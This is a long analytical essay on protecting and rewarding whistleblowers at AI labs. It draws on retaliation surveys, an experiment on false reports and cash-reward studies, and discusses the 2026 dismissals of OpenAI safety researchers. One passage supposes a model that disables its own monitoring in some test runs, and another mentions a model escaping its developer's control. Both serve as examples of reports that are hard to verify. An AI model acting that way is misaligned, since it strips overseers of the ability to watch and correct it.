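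The nonprofit could also negotiate some protection in its agreement with the lab. The agreement could allow confidential reports of danger to government agencies and guarantee the nonprofit access to the next model even after such a report. A lab might refuse these terms to a small nonprofit that needed its cooperation. Refusing would be harder if the leading evaluators all asked for the same terms, or if a regulator accepted safety tests only from evaluators that had them.

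## Do legal protection and rewards bring more reports, and are the reports true?

Whistleblowers often suffer for reporting, but estimates of how often range from about 15% to 82%, mainly because researchers have studied very different groups.

*Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* found that employers retaliated in 57% to 67% of its cases. It gives a range because the record was unclear for some people. Employers unfairly dismissed 20% to 30% of the whistleblowers, and fear of retaliation had discouraged at least 43% before they spoke.

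The 30 cases were drawn at random from lists of notable whistleblowers on Wikipedia and at the Government Accountability Project, an advocacy group. Those lists are unlikely to include people whose managers thanked them and fixed the problem. Only 13% of the sample had sought anonymity, but the share among all whistleblowers is probably higher, since anonymous whistleblowers make less memorable stories.

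Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009), in *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, started with 216 alleged frauds at large US companies, rather than with whistleblowers, and read about 800 news articles on each to work out who had first exposed it. Of the 17 employees who exposed a fraud under their own names, 14 (82%) said that their company had fired them, pushed them out or significantly changed their duties. Most of these companies later paid at least $3 million to settle lawsuits, so they had an unusually strong motive for revenge.

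Retaliation seems less common when ordinary workers report ordinary problems. The CFA Institute, an association of investment professionals, quotes a 2011 survey of US workers in which 65% of those who had seen wrongdoing said they reported it. Of those who reported it, 22% said they suffered retaliation. The risk to a safety researcher probably depends on what she reports. Reporting a late safety review may be fairly safe, while proving that executives lied to a regulator could be as dangerous as exposing a fraud.

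### Federal employees have strong protection, but many stay silent

US law has forbidden federal agencies to punish whistleblowers since 1978, and Congress strengthened the protections in 1989 and 1994. If legal protection were enough to make people report problems, federal employees should be reporting the problems they see.

The Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears federal employees' appeals, surveyed about 42,000 of them in 2010. According to its report *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), 11% had seen or had direct evidence of illegal or wasteful activity in the previous year. Of these, 35% did not report it. The other 65% include some who told only a friend or a colleague. The share of US workers who reported wrongdoing in the 2011 survey was also 65%, although most of those workers had much weaker protection. The two surveys asked about different kinds of wrongdoing, so the comparison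 is rough, but it gives no sign that federal employees are unusually willing to report.

About 43% of the federal employees who made a report said that others had identified them as the source. Of those, 36% said that managers had punished or threatened them, almost the same share as in 1992. If only identified employees were punished or threatened, that is about 15% of everyone who made a report. The true figure could be higher, because the survey couldn't reach people who had already left.

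Few said their agency had fired them. Among roughly 400 people who described threats or reprisals, half said they had received a poor performance appraisal and 64% said colleagues or managers had shunned them. The law forbids retaliatory appraisals but not shunning. If a lab promised never to dismiss a whistleblower, retaliation there might also shift towards smaller punishments.

The Board also asked all respondents what would affect a future decision to report wrongdoing. While 74% would worry about having enough proof and 54% about whether anyone would act, only 37% would worry about suspension, demotion or dismissal. By contrast, in the 2011 survey of US workers, 46% of those who saw wrongdoing but didn't report it gave fear of retaliation as a reason. Federal employees may worry less about dismissal because the law protects them. If so, protection has removed one obstacle but not the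 others. The federal employees were also predicting their own behaviour, and may have wanted to seem public-spirited.

The Board's earlier surveys seem more encouraging. In 1983, 69% of federal employees who knew of misconduct didn't report it, according to the GAO, which audits the government for Congress. By 1992, after Congress had passed the stronger law, the share was 40%. But the surveys may not have counted reports the same way, and there was no comparison group of employees the new law didn't cover.

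Legal rights also do little for people who don't trust their employer to respect those rights. Government Executive's *Survey of 11,000 feds underscores ‘layer cake of trauma’* (2026) describes widespread job losses across federal agencies after January 2025. Late that year, the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit, surveyed 11,083 federal employees and found that only 22.5% were confident they could report a suspected violation without retribution. Unhappy staff may have been more likely to respond, and the results aren't comparable with earlier official surveys. Still, a researcher at a government AI institute who sees her agency dismiss thousands of people may doubt that a 1978 law will protect her if she reports a problem.

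### Winning a retaliation claim

A researcher who loses her job may have to prove that her employer retaliated. OSHA, which handles retaliation complaints under many federal laws, decided 27,921 cases between 2006 and 2016 and dismissed 56% of them. Mechtenberg, Muehlheusser and Roider cite this figure in *Whistleblower Protection* (2018) while discussing claims without merit.

But a claim can be dismissed even if the original report was true. A researcher could be right that her lab skipped a safety test and still lose because she missed a deadline or because the law didn't cover her kind of job. The other 44% weren't necessarily all victories either, since some people may have withdrawn or settled for very little.

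A new law may not change what potential whistleblowers do if they expect to lose. Dyck and colleagues found no evidence that employees exposed a larger share of frauds after Sarbanes-Oxley gave them protection in 2002. Their data ended two years later, which was probably too soon for employees to learn whether the law worked.

People with secure reputations may need legal protection less. Dyck and colleagues also looked at financial analysts, who study companies for investors. Half of the analysts who exposed a fraud already ranked at the top of their profession, compared with about 10% of the other analysts covering the same companies. The top-ranked analysts may have felt safe enough to speak, or they may have been better at spotting fraud.

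### An experiment on false reports

Researchers rarely know how much wrongdoing in real workplaces goes unreported or how many reports are false. Mechtenberg and colleagues simulated a small workplace where they could observe both. Their 600 participants, nearly all students at the University of Hamburg, played 30 rounds in groups of four. Each group had an employer, an employee, a prosecutor and a bystander who could only lose money.

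The employer first decided whether to break a rule. Breaking it earned the employer 50 points and harmed the bystander. The employee chose in advance whether to report if the employer broke the rule and whether to report if the employer did not. The employee then learned what the employer had done, and the matching choice took effect. The prosecutor saw only whether there was a report and decided whether to pay for an investigation. Finally, the employer could dismiss the employee, who then earned nothing that round.

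Weak employees produced 30 points, strong employees produced 80, and a replacement would produce 70. An employer therefore gained by dismissing a weak employee but lost by dismissing a strong one. This gave weak employees a reason to make false reports whenever a report would protect their jobs.

The table compares three versions of the game. A false report is one that an employee made when the employer had done nothing wrong.

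| Result | No protection | Protection for anyone who reports | Protection only if an investigation confirms the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak employees who reported real misconduct | 76% | 97% | 92% |
| Strong employees who reported real misconduct | 64% | 89% | 80% |
| Weak employees who made false reports | 23% | 81% | 19% |
| Strong employees who made false reports | 14% | 38% | 5% |
| Reports that led to an investigation | 93% | 65% | 79% |

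Protecting everyone who reported brought in more true reports, but it increased false reports by more. The share of reports that were true fell from 71% to 58%, and prosecutors responded by investigating fewer of the reports.

These changes roughly cancelled out. Without protection, weak employees reported 76% of misconduct and prosecutors investigated 93% of reports, so about 71% of misconduct was reported and investigated. With protection, weak employees reported 97% and prosecutors investigated 65% of reports, which brought the share to about 63%. For strong employees, the share barely changed, from about 60% to 58%. This is consistent with employers breaking the rule about as often as before.

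Protecting only people whose reports proved correct worked better, because it removed the incentive to lie. But outside the laboratory, an investigation can take years. Mechtenberg and colleagues mention a German geriatric nurse who correctly reported her employer's misconduct and lost her job. Several German courts refused to reverse the dismissal before the European Court of Human Rights ruled in her favor.

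Investigations can also miss real misconduct. When Mechtenberg and colleagues made them miss it 30% of the time, employers broke the rule more often.

The experiment probably exaggerates the problem of false reports. Reports contained no evidence, so a prosecutor couldn't tell a detailed account from a bare accusation. A false report was also free and protected the employee completely for the round. Without that protection, weak employees were almost certain to lose their jobs, a much stronger temptation to lie than most real employees face.

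### Does protection shelter poor performers?

Managers sometimes complain that incompetent staff report problems to save their jobs. In the experiment, many weak employees did. The temptation could be large at an AI lab. The researcher in the earlier example receives 100 shares worth $500 each every month, so delaying her dismissal by six months would bring her $300,000 on top of her salary.

But with protection, weak employees also reported nearly all the real misconduct. Without it, employers dismissed 99% of the weak employees who reported, compared with 30% of the strong ones. A law that protected only good performers would lose many true reports and would encourage employers to describe every critic as a poor performer.

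It is better to judge the report separately from the person who made it. If a struggling researcher says that her lab falsified a test, an investigator can check the test records without judging her work. Under SB 53, for example, the lab can still dismiss her if it can prove that it would have done so without the report. Labs could make this easier to prove by keeping dated performance reviews that show which problems came before the report. It would be harder to prove if the lab had praised the researcher for two years and first criticized her work a week after she reported the problem.

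Even so, a lab may have to keep paying an underperforming researcher during a long dispute, and managers may avoid dismissing anyone who has ever complained. Faster decisions in these disputes would reduce both problems and would also help honest whistleblowers.

### Why a lack of complaints can be a bad sign

A lab with no complaints may have no problems, or it may have frightened everyone into silence. In *Corruption, Intimidation, and Whistle-blowing* (2014), Chassang and Padró i Miquel built a mathematical model of how such silence can arise. They called the result "silent corruption" in an earlier draft.

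Suppose a regulator inspects a lab only when it receives a report. The lab tells its four-person safety team that it will close the team if an inspector ever arrives. Because an inspection would prove that someone had talked, nobody reports anything. No inspector comes, so the lab never has to carry out its threat.

If the regulator also inspects some labs at random, the lab can no longer tell whether an inspection followed a report. Intimidation would then do the lab more harm, because to keep its threat believable it would have to close a useful team after every inspection, even when no one had reported anything.

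For the same reason, Chassang and Padró i Miquel argue that a regulator should not respond too predictably to reports. They suggest first encouraging complaints and then increasing enforcement, while keeping inspections from revealing any more about who complained. For example, a regulator might begin by inspecting 2% of teams without a report and 4% of those with one, and later raise the rates to 20% and 40%. An inspection is twice as likely after a report at both stages, so the lab learns no more from a later inspection about whether someone on the team reported a problem.

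The drawback is that the regulator deliberately leaves many reports uninvestigated. That may be acceptable for petty bribery, but it would be reckless if a researcher reported that a model was about to escape its developer's control. For serious dangers, a regulator would do better to investigate every report and also carry out many random inspections, so that an inspection doesn't reveal that someone made a report.

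Investigators already use simpler versions of this trick. One federal inspector general, an official who investigates an agency from within, told the Merit Systems Protection Board that an anonymous whistleblower should send a list of people who might know more and include her own name on it. If her evidence appears in the investigator's report, she will seem to have provided it in response to questions. Another advised against anonymity when only a handful of people know about the problem. Managers will probably guess who reported it anyway, and a whistleblower who gave her name can more easily prove that they knew she had reported it.

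A regulator that receives few reports from a lab could also survey the lab's staff, as the Board surveys federal employees, to find out how many have seen a problem and not reported it.

### Do cash rewards bring better information?

Rewards may give people enough reason to report despite the risk. Under the US False Claims Act, someone who exposes a fraud against the government can sue the company and usually keep 15% to 30% of the money recovered. Dyck and colleagues found that employees exposed 41% of the frauds in health care, where the government pays many of the bills, but only 14% in other industries. The share of weak lawsuits, those dismissed or settled for less than $3 million, was no higher in health care than in other industries.

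Health care may differ from other industries in other ways. *Cash-for-information whistleblower programs* (Dey, Heese and Pérez-Cavazos, 2021) provides a better test, using more than 5,000 lawsuits from 1994 to 2012. Three decisions by US appeals courts made it more profitable to sue under the False Claims Act, but each applied in only one part of the country, so the paper could compare courts that had to follow a decision with courts that did not.

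Whistleblowers filed 6.9% more lawsuits where the rewards rose. The government should reject baseless lawsuits quickly, but its investigations became 36.5% longer on average, and the shares of cases that it joined and that ended in settlements each rose by about 3%. A settlement doesn't prove that a company broke the law, but these results suggest that the extra lawsuits didn't include many baseless ones. Whistleblowers also didn't become less likely to raise the problem inside the company first.

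Rewards can also make up for lost income. Dey and colleagues estimated that whistleblowers lost up to about $6,500 a year, or 8.6%, compared with similar colleagues. They expected a whistleblower to receive about $140,000 on average, enough to cover more than 20 years of such losses. They estimated income from the typical earnings in each person's neighbourhood, so they would miss a pay cut that didn't make someone move house. Rewards also vary widely. Three whistleblowers in the study by Dyck and colleagues received between $35 million and $70 million each, while many people who sue get nothing.

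The researcher in the earlier examples would lose $2 million if her lab dismissed her, and $140,000 would replace only 7% of that. A reward of 10% of the penalty would cover her loss only if the lab paid at least $20 million. SB 53 offers no rewards, and even 30% of its largest fine would be $300,000. A danger that broke no law would bring no fine, so a reward based on fines would pay nothing to someone who reported it.

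Money may not motivate most whistleblowers. At least 26 of the 30 people in the case studies seemed to act partly on moral grounds, while eight had some financial motive. But only four of them had used a legal process that could have paid them. In the federal survey, 16% said a cash award would matter to their decision, though others may have been too embarrassed to admit it. A reward could even deter people who don't want to look greedy, but experiments on this have had mixed results.

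In the Hamburg experiment, prosecutors who expected false reports also ignored true ones. This casts doubt on the argument in *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* that false tips do little harm as long as investigators reject them. The US financial regulator received about 24,980 tips in 2024 and rewarded 47 whistleblowers. Critics say it has 30 to 50 staff to sort tips, which would mean at least 500 tips per person a year. An AI office with too few staff might receive excellent tips and never read them properly.

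### Can investigators check a report about AI?

An investigator can check a report of fraud by comparing invoices with bank records. Some reports about AI are just as easy to check. If a researcher says that her lab skipped a test or changed a result, the lab's computer logs may show whether she is right, provided that the investigator can see them. But companies' ownership of their algorithms makes outside scrutiny difficult, as Katyal (2019) points out in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*.

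A claim about how a model behaves is harder to check. Suppose a researcher reports that a model disables its own monitoring in one run out of 100. An investigator who repeats the test 50 times has about a 60% chance of seeing nothing wrong. She would need roughly 300 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behavior at least once. She may also be testing the wrong version if the lab has updated the model since the report.

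Many safety researchers also make predictions about future models. An investigator can check whether the evidence for a prediction is real and whether other experts find the reasoning plausible, but not whether the prediction is true. By the time anyone knows, it may be too late to act on it.

Protecting researchers only when their reports are proven would therefore work badly in AI. An honest researcher could report a rare but real danger and lose her job because the investigator didn't run enough tests to find it. Requiring only a reasonable belief would protect her, but it would also lead to more mistaken reports. Researchers may not know whether their belief is reasonable, and the study of 30 cases recommends an advice service that could tell them before they report.

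Better records would reduce mistakes. A rule could require labs to preserve a copy of the model and its test logs as soon as someone reports a danger, so that investigators could repeat the tests on the same system. A researcher who knew this evidence would survive might also worry less about whether she had enough proof.

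## What have dismissals, resignations and open letters at AI labs shown?

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Why OpenAI dismissed them is a separate question from whether their former colleagues now speak less. A company can have a good reason for a dismissal and still frighten colleagues who don't know the reason, and it can dismiss people unfairly but frighten hardly anyone if colleagues believe its explanation.

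### Why did OpenAI dismiss the three researchers?

The dispute seems to have started on September 1, when The Information reported on the design of Astra, a new OpenAI model. The design reportedly improved the model's performance but made its reasoning harder for humans to see. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which relays Wall Street Journal reporting, OpenAI suspected a leak and tried to find its source. Its security staff called the three researchers into meetings, asked them to unlock their personal phones, and then asked to see their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging app.

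OpenAI suspected them of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, who then worked at Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit. Some of the Signal chats were set to delete messages after a certain time. Many people use this setting for ordinary privacy, so it is weak evidence that they leaked anything, but the deleted messages might have shown who was right.

OpenAI first accused three fired safety team members of mishandling sensitive information, then described a pattern of misconduct with several violations, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). OpenAI also told NPR that the three had broken its policies more than once. In a memo to staff, an unnamed research leader wrote, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

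The researchers report that OpenAI gave each of them a different reason.

| Researcher | Work at OpenAI | Reason the researcher reports hearing | The researcher's reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak | Technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation | The way he communicated with METR | Talking to METR was his job |
| Balesni | Testing models, and working with other companies to keep models possible to monitor | Speaking too much to outside safety organisations | He removed sensitive details before sharing material and kept his managers informed |
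| Wang | Co-leading work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a model is safe | Opening an executive's email | She had access for recruiting, and the IT department failed to remove it when she asked |

Korbak says OpenAI gave him its reason for dismissing him only verbally. By his account, the company's head of safety told him that it no longer trusted him, and a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. Balesni says OpenAI implied he had leaked intellectual property, which he denies. Wang says she accidentally clicked on a sensitive email because an executive's messages appeared in the same inbox as her own, and that she told the executive within minutes.

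All three deny being the source of the article about Astra. Korbak and colleagues wrote that they had no reason to leak the story, because it undermined their attempts to get companies to agree on limits for models that humans can't monitor. Their explanation is plausible, but people who oppose a design may also want the public to know about it. Their campaign for limits may be part of why OpenAI suspected them.

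OpenAI's public statements do not make clear how much its contacts with METR influenced the dismissals. It did not link the two when it spoke to Fortune. But it told NPR that the mishandling of information "went beyond" work with an outside evaluation group, which suggests that this work was at least part of its complaint. Korbak's account fits the NPR statement better.

OpenAI may have had good reasons to withhold the details. Employers often avoid publishing accusations against individuals, and a full explanation might reveal the information the company wanted to protect. OpenAI was also unusually worried about spying, because the authorities had recently arrested an engineer accused of bugging an executive meeting room. A company can't protect its secrets if each employee decides which details are safe to share.

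Both sides could be partly right. The Hugging Face investigation had no precedent, and Korbak and colleagues say OpenAI was still developing its policies during their work. They may have broken a written rule that everyone involved had been ignoring, in which case OpenAI could truthfully cite the rule even though the researchers had followed normal practice.

In that case, as in a retaliation claim under SB 53, it would help to know how OpenAI treated other people who did the same thing. OpenAI could let an outside investigator check this without publishing anyone's messages.

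### Congress asks for an explanation

On October 29, twenty Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to Sam Altman, asking him to promise not to dismiss whistleblowers who share safety information (Constantin, 2026, *Twenty House Democrats press OpenAI over fired safety researchers*). They also sent 11 sets of questions to be answered by November 13, including what the three fired researchers had shared, with whom, and why it justified dismissal. The lawmakers also asked whether OpenAI had dismissed anyone else for raising safety concerns or talking to safety groups. They could not force OpenAI to answer because their party did not control the House at the time.

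The three researchers' own account doesn't quite match the lawmakers' description of them as "apparent whistleblowers". They say that they did their jobs and never gave OpenAI's confidential information to outsiders. They do not say that they reported wrongdoing to METR, so a promise to protect whistleblowers might not have helped them. It is also unclear whether SB 53 would have covered their conversations, because it doesn't protect reports to outside evaluators.

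The lawmakers also cited a New York Times report that two OpenAI employees had warned executives, months before the Hugging Face breach, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives reportedly replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time.

If this account is correct, those two employees were willing to speak up, but it achieved nothing. Stronger job security would not have changed the executives' answer. The case also suggests that staff may argue a lot inside a lab without outsiders hearing about it. According to the lawmakers, OpenAI did not mention the warnings when it answered an earlier letter from them in August.

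### Do their former colleagues now speak less?

Most of the evidence that OpenAI's staff are now afraid comes from the people it dismissed. They made this claim in their letter, and Wang separately warned remaining staff that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why".

The three know many people at OpenAI and may have heard these fears directly. But they also want to show that the company treated them badly, and reports of a frightened workforce help their case. Current employees could provide better evidence, although the most frightened would be the least likely to speak. Forlini describes staff continuing to discuss the dismissals, but people who complain freely to friends at work may still say nothing to a manager.

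Even if OpenAI's denial is true and it never dismisses people for raising concerns, a researcher may be afraid because she isn't sure of that. Suppose she thinks that talking frankly to METR carries a 2% risk of dismissal if OpenAI's account is true and a 20% risk if the researchers' account is true. If she thinks there is a 75% chance that OpenAI's account is right and a 25% chance that the researchers' is, her estimate of the risk is 6.5%, more than three times what it would be if she fully believed OpenAI.

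If she has $2 million to lose, like the researcher in earlier examples, her expected loss from talking rises from $40,000 to $130,000. These figures are invented, but they show why a company may frighten people without convincing them that it acted unfairly.

Any new caution would probably affect conversations with outsiders more than arguments in meetings, because Korbak and Balesni say they got into trouble for talking to outsiders. This could make outside testing worse. When an evaluator asks why a model behaved strangely, a researcher who feels safe may give a quick, informal answer, while a nervous one might ask the legal department first and reply a week later with a sentence that reveals little.

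OpenAI and METR could check whether this has happened by comparing how often staff contacted METR, and how much they told it, before and after October 1. They would have to allow for the end of the main Hugging Face investigation, when contacts would have fallen anyway. OpenAI could also check whether staff are submitting fewer safety concerns or writing fewer critical comments on launch plans. A fall in all of these would be stronger evidence than a fall in any one.

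Clearer rules might reduce the fear even if they were strict, because researchers who know exactly which model details they must not share can discuss everything else with more confidence. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to state clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, and OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

Complaints of a chilling effect at OpenAI also predate these dismissals. In August 2024 Daniel Kokotajlo, who had left OpenAI that spring, told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on staff who tried to publish research about the risks of artificial general intelligence. He also complained that the company's communications and lobbying staff had gained influence over what researchers could publish.

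By contrast, Korbak and colleagues say that staff at OpenAI could disagree openly until October 2026. OpenAI may have become more tolerant after Kokotajlo left, or it may have allowed frank arguments inside the company while restricting publications. The three also had a reason to praise the old culture, because that makes the change seem worse. Researchers should not assume that all of the caution at OpenAI today began with the dismissals.

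### Earlier disputes over leaks and dissent

In April 2024, OpenAI dismissed two researchers over alleged leaks, according to a report by The Information relayed in The Decoder's *OpenAI fires two AI safety researchers for alleged leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, which was trying to find ways to control AI systems much more capable than humans. Pavel Izmailov worked on reasoning and had spent some time on safety. Silicon UK added that the dismissals followed an internal investigation, but that it was unclear what the two had supposedly leaked.

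Aschenbrenner said that he had shared a harmless brainstorming document about safety with three outside researchers after removing sensitive material. OpenAI considered some of what remained confidential. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Aschenbrenner said he had also sent board members a memo criticising the company's security, and that OpenAI told him the memo was a major reason for his dismissal. OpenAI denied that his security concerns had led to his dismissal. thezvi noted in *OpenAI #8* that the details come from Aschenbrenner himself.

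Aschenbrenner's case closely resembles Balesni's. Both men worked with outside researchers and say they removed sensitive details first, and OpenAI accused both of mishandling information. This may be because OpenAI uses its information rules to remove critics. Office politics may also have contributed to Aschenbrenner's dismissal, since he was an ally of Ilya Sutskever, who had taken part in the failed attempt to remove Altman in November 2023.

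Even a company that enforced its rules fairly might dismiss a disproportionate number of safety researchers, because their work often involves talking to outsiders. Suppose one in 1,000 conversations with outsiders leads to a serious breach. A safety researcher who has 200 such conversations a year is about ten times as likely to commit a breach as an engineer who has 20. We would need to compare employees with similar amounts of outside contact to know whether OpenAI treats safety researchers more harshly.

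OpenAI's disputed dismissal of a senior safety executive in early 2026 did not involve a leak. She had opposed a plan to let ChatGPT produce erotica, according to KFGO's summary of a Wall Street Journal report. The company said she had discriminated against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". Outsiders again do not know whether the company would have dismissed her if she had kept quiet.

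In 2020, Google told Timnit Gebru, who co-led its AI ethics team, to withdraw a paper about the risks of large language models or remove the names of Google staff from it. She set conditions for staying and offered to agree on a leaving date if Google refused them. Google then announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said that she had not resigned and that Google had fired her. Google's head of AI said that the paper did not meet the company's standards for publication.

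After Gebru's departure, more than 2,000 Google employees signed a letter supporting her, and her co-lead, Margaret Mitchell, criticised the company publicly. Mitchell also searched her own work emails for evidence that Google had treated Gebru unfairly. Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying that she had moved confidential files outside the company.

A dismissal can lead to public protest and also make some people more cautious. A Google researcher might have signed the letter with thousands of others and then quietly dropped a critical section from her next paper. Counting signatures would not have shown journalists how often this happened.

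### Do people speak mainly after they leave?

Some of the best-known criticisms of AI labs have come from people who had just resigned. Jan Leike announced his resignation from OpenAI in May 2024 (Fortune, 2024). A few days later, he wrote on X that safety had taken a back seat to "shiny products" and that his team had struggled to get enough computing power.

Leike had already argued with OpenAI's leaders before he resigned. He wrote that he had disagreed with them about the company's priorities for some time before reaching a breaking point. He made the disagreement public when he left.

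Miles Brundage, who had advised OpenAI on whether it and the world were ready for artificial general intelligence, left in October 2024. He wrote in a farewell essay that he wanted to be more independent and that OpenAI's many reviewers made it hard to publish on every topic he thought important, though he accepted that a company could reasonably impose some restrictions. Job security would not have made it easier for him to publish, because an employee who cannot be dismissed may still need permission.

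Tom Cunningham, an economist at OpenAI rather than a safety researcher, made a related complaint when he left in 2025. He told colleagues that the economic research team faced a growing tension between doing rigorous research and acting as an advocate for the company. Wired later reported on his message. OpenAI's chief strategy officer told staff that the company should take responsibility for solving the problems its technology creates as well as studying them. Cunningham went to work for METR.

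Cunningham's criticism would have remained inside OpenAI if nobody had told a reporter about it. Other departing employees may have written similar messages that never became public. Press reports therefore probably understate the share of people who criticise a lab when they leave, but also the share who criticise it while they still work there.

Reasons other than fear may explain why people are more critical after they leave. Some resign because they have lost hope of changing the company, so those who leave are likely to be unhappier than those who stay. People who have left also have more time to write, and journalists are more interested in a researcher who has just resigned than in one who makes the same criticism and stays.

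Comparing what the same people said before and after leaving would help show how much fear matters. If they had made similar criticisms internally for years, as Leike seems to have done, leaving mainly changed who heard them. If they first raised a specific danger after finding a new job, fear is a more likely explanation for their earlier silence.

### People who spoke while they still had jobs

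The open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, published in June 2024, had 13 signers. They asked AI companies to provide an anonymous reporting channel, stop using agreements that forbid criticism about risks, and support open criticism as long as it didn't reveal trade secrets. Their boldest request was that companies not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risks after other ways of raising them had failed.

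Six of the eight signers who were former employees of AI labs gave their names, but only one of the five current employees did, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously. These numbers are very small, but they are what we would expect if current staff feared retaliation more than former staff.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to make it possible to slow the development of the most advanced AI. By Korbak and colleagues' count, 394 of the signers worked at OpenAI, compared with four signers of the 2024 letter who worked there at the time.

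The two letters made different demands, so the hundredfold increase in signers doesn't measure how much more willing people became to dissent. The 2024 signers criticised their own employers' contracts and secrecy. The 2026 signers asked a government to act, which a company might support if the same limits applied to its competitors. Some people may have signed in 2026 because the Hugging Face breach had just made the danger seem more real, not because they felt safer speaking out.

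Evan Hubinger was still working at Anthropic when he publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon's warning in September 2026. Hubinger put the chance that AI could kill all humans within the next decade at more than 10%, Stanciuc reported. He also wrote that Anthropic was "trying its best" but "not clearly on track" to solve the problem of controlling superintelligent AI.

It was remarkable for a senior employee to write this about his company's main safety problem. But he also praised his employer's efforts, which probably made his bleak judgement easier for Anthropic to accept.

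### Is there safety in numbers?

So many people may have signed in July 2026 because a lab can't easily dismiss hundreds of employees at once. Suppose a lab would dismiss three signers of an open letter, chosen at random. Each signer's chance of losing her job is 75% if four employees sign, but less than 1% if 394 do. If dismissal would cost her $2 million, her expected loss falls from $1.5 million to about $15,000.

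If 393 colleagues have already signed, one more name will hardly affect what the government does. In the earlier model, both *q*, the chance of retaliation, and *p*, the chance that speaking changes the outcome, become very small. People may sign anyway because it takes only a minute or because they would be ashamed not to.

A large number of signatures can't protect the first people to sign unless they know others will join them. An organiser can solve this by collecting names privately and publishing them only when there are enough. The 2024 signers relied on anonymity instead, which works for a small group but makes it harder for readers to judge who is speaking. If some of the 2026 signers also withheld their names from the public, the total overstates how much risk the signers took.

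It is also unlikely that OpenAI dismissed Wang just for supporting a slower pace, because hundreds of her colleagues supported it, publicly or privately, in the same letter. OpenAI may still have resented her for being more influential than most of them. A company that wanted to discourage a large group could also punish a few prominent members, in which case assuming random selection would understate the risk to leaders.

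Only a few people at Anthropic publicly supported Coxon when Hubinger spoke, so safety in numbers doesn't explain why he did. Safety in numbers also can't help employees who know something that few others know. If only two employees have seen that a lab is failing to monitor its models, they can't recruit 392 colleagues to report it with them without telling those colleagues about the problem. Open letters are therefore better suited to general warnings than to reports of a particular failure.

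### Are safety researchers too valuable to punish?

Strong demand for safety researchers could make them bolder, because a lab may hesitate to dismiss someone it can't easily replace, and researchers may expect to find another job if they are dismissed. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks of criticising OpenAI, so the criticism didn't get him blacklisted everywhere. In January 2026 Anthropic was still attracting alignment researchers from OpenAI, including Andrea Vallone, a senior safety research leader (Brandom, 2026, *The AI lab revolving door spins ever faster*).

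This explanation fits Hubinger well. He leads a research team at a top lab, and other employers would probably be eager to hire him. A junior researcher with the same opinion may have fewer options. If being in demand makes people speak out, well-known researchers should be much more outspoken than junior colleagues who have seen the same problems. Nobody seems to have compared the two groups at the labs.

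Demand for staff also doesn't explain the difference between the two open letters well. The people who signed anonymously in 2024 did so even though they worked at one of the world's most famous AI companies and its rivals were already competing for staff. They may have worried more about their equity than about finding work, because a new salary doesn't automatically replace shares lost by leaving.

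Being in demand may help a researcher less after an accusation of leaking. A rival lab might welcome someone who resigned because she thought her employer was careless about safety, but it would probably be more cautious about someone whose employer accused her of sharing model designs with outsiders, because it has secrets of its own. OpenAI's allegation could therefore harm Korbak, Wang and Balesni more than the dismissal itself. How quickly other labs hire them, and for what work, would show how seriously those labs take the allegation.

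A vigorous job market can also reduce the amount of criticism, because it makes quiet resignation easier.

### Do managers simply allow this kind of criticism?

Staff may also speak out because they expect their managers to tolerate it. After Coxon resigned, some AI executives joined calls to slow the development of the most advanced models. A company whose chief executive had publicly called for a slowdown would find it awkward to dismiss a researcher for saying the same thing.

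If employers' tolerance matters most, we would expect staff to speak freely about dangers their managers also discuss and to avoid subjects that could embarrass the company. Much of the public record fits this. Hubinger discussed extinction, and the letter in July asked the government to make slowing down possible. In 2024, most of the people who criticised OpenAI's restrictions on speech while still working there withheld their names.

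But the July signers could not have been copying the calls for a slowdown that followed Coxon's resignation, because he resigned two months after they signed. Some signers may have helped persuade their managers. Tolerance can also grow because staff speak up and face no consequences, so it is hard to tell whether tolerance or dissent came first.

Managers who welcome criticism in general may still object to how someone makes it. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations of the three researchers it had just dismissed, apparently including those about outside auditors and keeping models possible to monitor. The disagreement was about what information the researchers could share to act on those recommendations. This limit matters to safety researchers because outsiders often can't assess a danger without technical details.

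Managers can also withdraw their tolerance at any time. On September 12, Altman promised outside evaluators employee-like access to OpenAI. Less than three weeks later, the company dismissed its main technical contact with METR. OpenAI insisted that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", ABC News reported, and CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quoted the company's claim of a "thorough investigation". Without seeing that investigation, staff can't tell whether OpenAI had become less tolerant or had found a breach it would always have punished.

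Of the three explanations, tolerance seems to best explain what current staff say in public, and safety in numbers how so many of them could say it together. Strong demand probably helps a few prominent people. All three explain broad warnings better than specific reports. A researcher who finds a falsified test result may have no allies, may know something her manager wants to hide, and may be accused of something that puts off other employers.

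### Silent staff leave no record

These cases include only people who spoke up. Two labs could each have ten public critics even if 20 employees had serious concerns at one and 200 did at the other. Half of the concerned employees would have spoken at the first lab, but only 5% at the second. A newspaper reader would see ten critics at each lab and might conclude that their staff were equally free to speak.

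The number of critics can rise while employees become more afraid to speak. If a frightening incident increases the number of worried employees from 20 to 200, and the share who speak falls from 50% to 10%, the number of critics rises from 10 to 20. The Hugging Face breach may have made more employees worried, so the large number of signatures that month doesn't show that each worried person felt freer to speak.

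AIWI's planned survey of lab staff could help find the missing cases, especially if it also covered former staff, including those who never criticised their employer. Repeating the survey after a dismissal could show whether staff who find problems have become less likely to report them, even if the number of public critics stays the same.
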